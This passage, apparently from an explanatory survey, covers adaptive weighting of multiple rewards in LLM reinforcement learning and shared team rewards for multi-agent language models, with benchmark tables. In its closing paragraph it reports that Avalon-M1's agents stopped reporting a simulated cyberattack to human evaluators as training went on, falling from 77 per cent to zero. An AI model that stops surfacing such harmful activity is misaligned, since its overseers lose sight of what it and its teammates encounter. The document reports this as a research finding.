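V_i = 1 + λ × σ_i / μ_i

P_i = softplus(−k_p × Δ_i)

Here μ̄ is the mean of all the μ_i, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x), a smooth function that is always positive. S_i is high when a reward lags behind the others, V_i when it varies a lot for its size, and P_i when it stalls or falls. A tiny constant added to μ_i prevents division by zero. With K rewards, the new weights are

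w_i = K × S_i V_i P_i / Σ_j S_j V_j P_j

so they always average 1.

For example, suppose accuracy averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, format and length each average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and none of the averages is changing. With Yuan and colleagues' default settings of k_s = k_p = 5 and λ = 1, the weight on accuracy becomes 2.73 and the other two become about 0.14 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.27 instead of 2, and a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 2.73 instead of 1.

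The table shows the average scores on three mathematics tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP was the most accurate and also beat the better of two earlier adaptive rules, which scored 51.2. But fixed weights had a higher equally weighted total, averaging 75 compared with 67 for AMRP. AMRP is an improvement here only if accuracy matters more than format and length. Most people would agree that it does, but that judgement isn't part of the three rewards.

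The second set of fixed weights was also a weak test of how well hand-chosen weights can perform. At these weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, the same as a correct answer that fails on format and length. A higher fixed weight on accuracy would have favoured the correct answer, but Yuan and colleagues did not report one.

AMRP raised accuracy much less with other training algorithms than with GRPO, from 52.5 to 57.2 with GDPO and from 54.3 to 57.8 with PPO. Much of the 23-point gain with GRPO therefore came from preventing a collapse that was less severe with the other algorithms.

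The benefit also depended on how much the rewards competed. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions with citations, the average of its correctness and citation scores rose from 59.2 with fixed weights to 75.6. In open-ended conversation, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to improve together, the average rose only from 81.0 to 81.6.

AMRP replaces the fixed weights with five settings: λ, k_s, k_p, the amount of smoothing and the number of steps between updates. Yuan and colleagues used different values for different tasks, for example k_s = 5 for mathematics and 10 for one of the citation datasets. The choice of values matters less than it did for the fixed weights, since all the values they tried in mathematics gave an accuracy between 54.5 and 60.7.

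The differences between these settings may be mostly noise, because the main results come from single runs. At the default smoothing, when a reward's average changes by 0.01 per step, P_i changes by only about 4 per cent, yet removing this factor lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The AIME test also has only 30 different problems, so AMRP's 14-percentage-point lead over the best earlier rule on that test amounts to about four problems.

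AMRP also assumes that the rewards have comparable scales. If the best possible score is 0.3 on one reward and 0.9 on another, the first will appear to lag even when the model cannot improve it.

### Weights based on a target score

A designer can avoid comparing rewards with each other by giving each one a target. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a model that judges which of two responses is better. The model can write out a discussion between several speakers before reaching a verdict. Its four rewards are for a correct outcome, useful discussion, efficiency (holding a discussion when it helps and skipping it when it doesn't) and format.

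If ρ_k is the target for reward k and R̄_k is its current average, the gap is δ_k = ρ_k − R̄_k. The rule first calculates a proposed weight:

w̃_k = w_k × (1 + α⁺ δ_k) if the reward is below its target

w̃_k = w_k × (1 + α⁻ δ_k) if it is at or above its target

It limits w̃_k to a set range and then moves the weight towards it:

w_k ← β w_k + (1 − β) w̃_k

Qian and colleagues set α⁺ = 0.5, α⁻ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, and updated the weights every five steps. The outcome reward started with a weight of 5 and had a target of 0.95. If its average is 0.75, the gap is 0.2, the proposed weight is 5.5, and the new weight is 5.35. If the average stays at 0.75, the weight gets close to its upper limit of 10 after about ten updates.

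Like a Lagrange multiplier, the weight rises while a reward is below its target. Once the reward reaches the target, the weight hardly falls. The format reward has a target of 0.99, so even a perfect score exceeds it by only 0.01, and each update then lowers the weight by 0.07 per cent. The rule therefore changes the balance between rewards mainly by raising the weights of those that have not reached their targets.

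The limits on the weights also strongly affect their ratios. Only these ratios affect training, because GDPO normalises the final sum. The weight on the discussion reward starts at 2 and cannot exceed 4. If both the discussion and outcome rewards stay below their targets, their weights end up near 4 and 10, the same ratio as at the start. The weights therefore keep the relative importance the designers first chose unless some rewards reach their targets well before others.

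The table shows accuracy on two tests for models that judge responses. The first row is for the model after it learned to imitate panel discussions but before reinforcement learning.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0 | 85.6 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7 | 85.0 |
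| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3 | 87.5 |

With fixed weights, reinforcement learning helped little, and GRPO made the model worse on RewardBench. Adaptive weights raised GDPO's scores by 1.6 and 2.6 points. The comparison includes only one set of fixed weights for each algorithm, so better fixed weights might have closed part of the gap.

The rule also requires choosing 20 numbers to adjust four weights: a starting weight, a target and two limits for each reward, plus four shared settings. Some are easy to choose, such as a target close to 1 for the format reward. Qian and colleagues did not report how sensitive the results are to the others.

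Other rules from 2026 use different signals to choose which rewards to emphasize. *SAW* (2026) uses each reward's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean. In its tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing, but in mathematics the opposite happened. A schedule that always moved from format to correctness would have suited only one of the two tasks. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts the weights according to how close each reward is to saturation, and becomes ordinary GDPO when one of its settings is zero. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) instead changes how much of each reward's advantage goes to each part of a response, and can be combined with adaptive weights.

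All these rules balance several rewards for one model. Even in JudgePanel, a single model writes every speaker's part, so the speakers have no separate interests. If each reward belonged to a different agent, AMRP would give more weight to whichever agent received the least. This weighting would be a judgement about fairness, but it would not ensure that each agent had a reason to cooperate.

### Rewarding a team of models

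When developers train several language models to work together, they have to decide how much to reward each model for the team's success. They can also reward teamwork directly, as DeepSeek did in preliminary experiments described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). A lead agent creates teammates, assigns them tasks and combines their work, and all the agents edit the same files. The reward combines the team's performance on the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for taking a long time.

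DeepSeek measured time by the longest chain of steps that had to happen one after another. If two agents work in parallel, one for 10 minutes and the other for 6, and the lead agent then needs 2 minutes to combine their results, the team's time is 12 minutes, not 18. The calculation uses fixed speeds for reading and writing text, so a busy server has less effect on the reward.

A bonus for communication, like the influence reward, can encourage messages that help nobody, while the time penalty discourages messages that delay the work. DeepSeek reports neither the coefficients for these two terms nor results without them, so we can't tell whether the balance was right or whether the team needed the bonus.

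The teams did better than single agents at every time limit tested. On ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks, 30.0 per cent of team attempts were nearly or fully successful after eight hours, compared with 20.4 per cent for a single agent. On the harder FrontierSWE v2, teams averaged 32.9 per cent after 20 hours and single agents averaged 28.2 per cent. Both had the same amount of time, but the teams could use more computing power because several agents can work at once.

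Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 without a communication bonus. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. The algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same task and gives all the agents in an attempt the same advantage. This corresponds to setting OpenAI Five's team spirit to full sharing from the start.

Zarov and colleagues used a deadline instead of a time penalty, raising it from two hours to just over five during training. The team keeps the reward it has earned when time runs out, so working in parallel increases the reward if it gets more done. A deadline avoids deciding how many points a minute is worth, but someone still has to choose the schedule. It also gives no reason to finish early, because two teams with the same return before the deadline earn the same reward.

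Zarov and colleagues still set some reward terms by hand. They penalised mistakes in using tools and teams that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, and set the weight of the second penalty separately for each environment. Without that penalty, a chief executive agent might have learned to do all the work alone.

After training, a team with up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher across all 16. Much of this gain came from writing more text. On the benchmarks where teams led, a single agent that wrote as much text recovered about four fifths of the combined gain, but took around three times as long. Teams did worse on some programming tests, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the score fell from 48.3 to 41.6 per cent.

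### Shared and individual rewards in the same task

Avalon-M1 had no comparison group with individual rewards. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, provide one. They trained teams of four copies of a small language model, with no leader and no assigned roles. The agents decide for themselves when to send and read messages. Each team's reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

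where S is 1 if at least one agent finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half of its allowance earns 0.875, one that uses all of it earns 0.75, and a team that fails earns nothing.

The algorithm compares eight teams on each problem and normalises their rewards as GRPO does. If all eight succeed, they differ only in the number of tokens used, and almost any positive weight would produce the same advantages as 0.25. The weight matters when some teams succeed and others fail, because it then determines how much a success that used few tokens counts compared with one that used many.

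In the first task, each of four agents receives a private number, and one of them has to submit all four numbers in order. Teams with a shared reward succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts, compared with 13 per cent when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct answer. Under individual rewards, agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, since sending a number helps only the sender's teammates.

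In the second task, the agents search a branching maze for an exit. Individual rewards worked about as well as a shared reward. Any agent can reach the exit alone, but reports from its teammates help. Removing these messages from teams with a shared reward lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

The first task shows that some sharing is necessary, but not how much, because Jha and colleagues tested only the two extremes. An agent gives up very little by sending a number and helps the other agents a lot, so a small social weight might be enough to make sending it worthwhile. The researchers also trained each version only once, on small models, so the exact success rates could change in new runs.

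### What a shared reward leaves open

A shared reward fixes the social weight between teammates at full sharing, leaving no weight to choose. This is reasonable when one developer owns all the agents and cares only about the team's result, because the agents then have no interests of their own that the developer needs to respect. If the agents had different owners, the owners would still have to agree to full sharing.

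Sharing rewards fully can still make learning difficult, as it did in Cleanup. Language models may cope better because they can read, write and follow instructions before team training begins. In the maze, teams that did not first learn from demonstrations did no better than agents trained alone. Even when there is only one reward, it can still be unclear how to divide the credit. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) keeps the correctness of the final answer as the only team reward, but uses written scoring criteria to adjust how much credit the helpers receive for it.

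The developer also has to define the team's result. Jha and colleagues defined it as the best answer from any agent. They rejected the sum because it would grow with team size, and the average because it would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue about the answer. Other developers reward many separate events. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) includes reward terms for progress, useful messages, tool errors, answering too early and doing nothing.

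Agents trained on a shared reward do not necessarily cooperate in other situations. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 in games it had not trained on. In a Stag Hunt, the share of agents choosing to hunt the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent during training, as agents came to prefer the safe payoff. In a public goods game without punishment, average contributions rose to 81 per cent of what agents had, then fell to 31 per cent and recovered to only about half. With punishment, contributions stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

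A team's reward also gives no weight to people outside the team unless the developer includes them. In a simulated cyberattack, Avalon-M1's agents kept refusing to take part throughout training, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the attack to human evaluators fell from 77 per cent to zero. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting, but did not test this. They plan to try rewarding it, which would add another term to the sum and another weight to choose.
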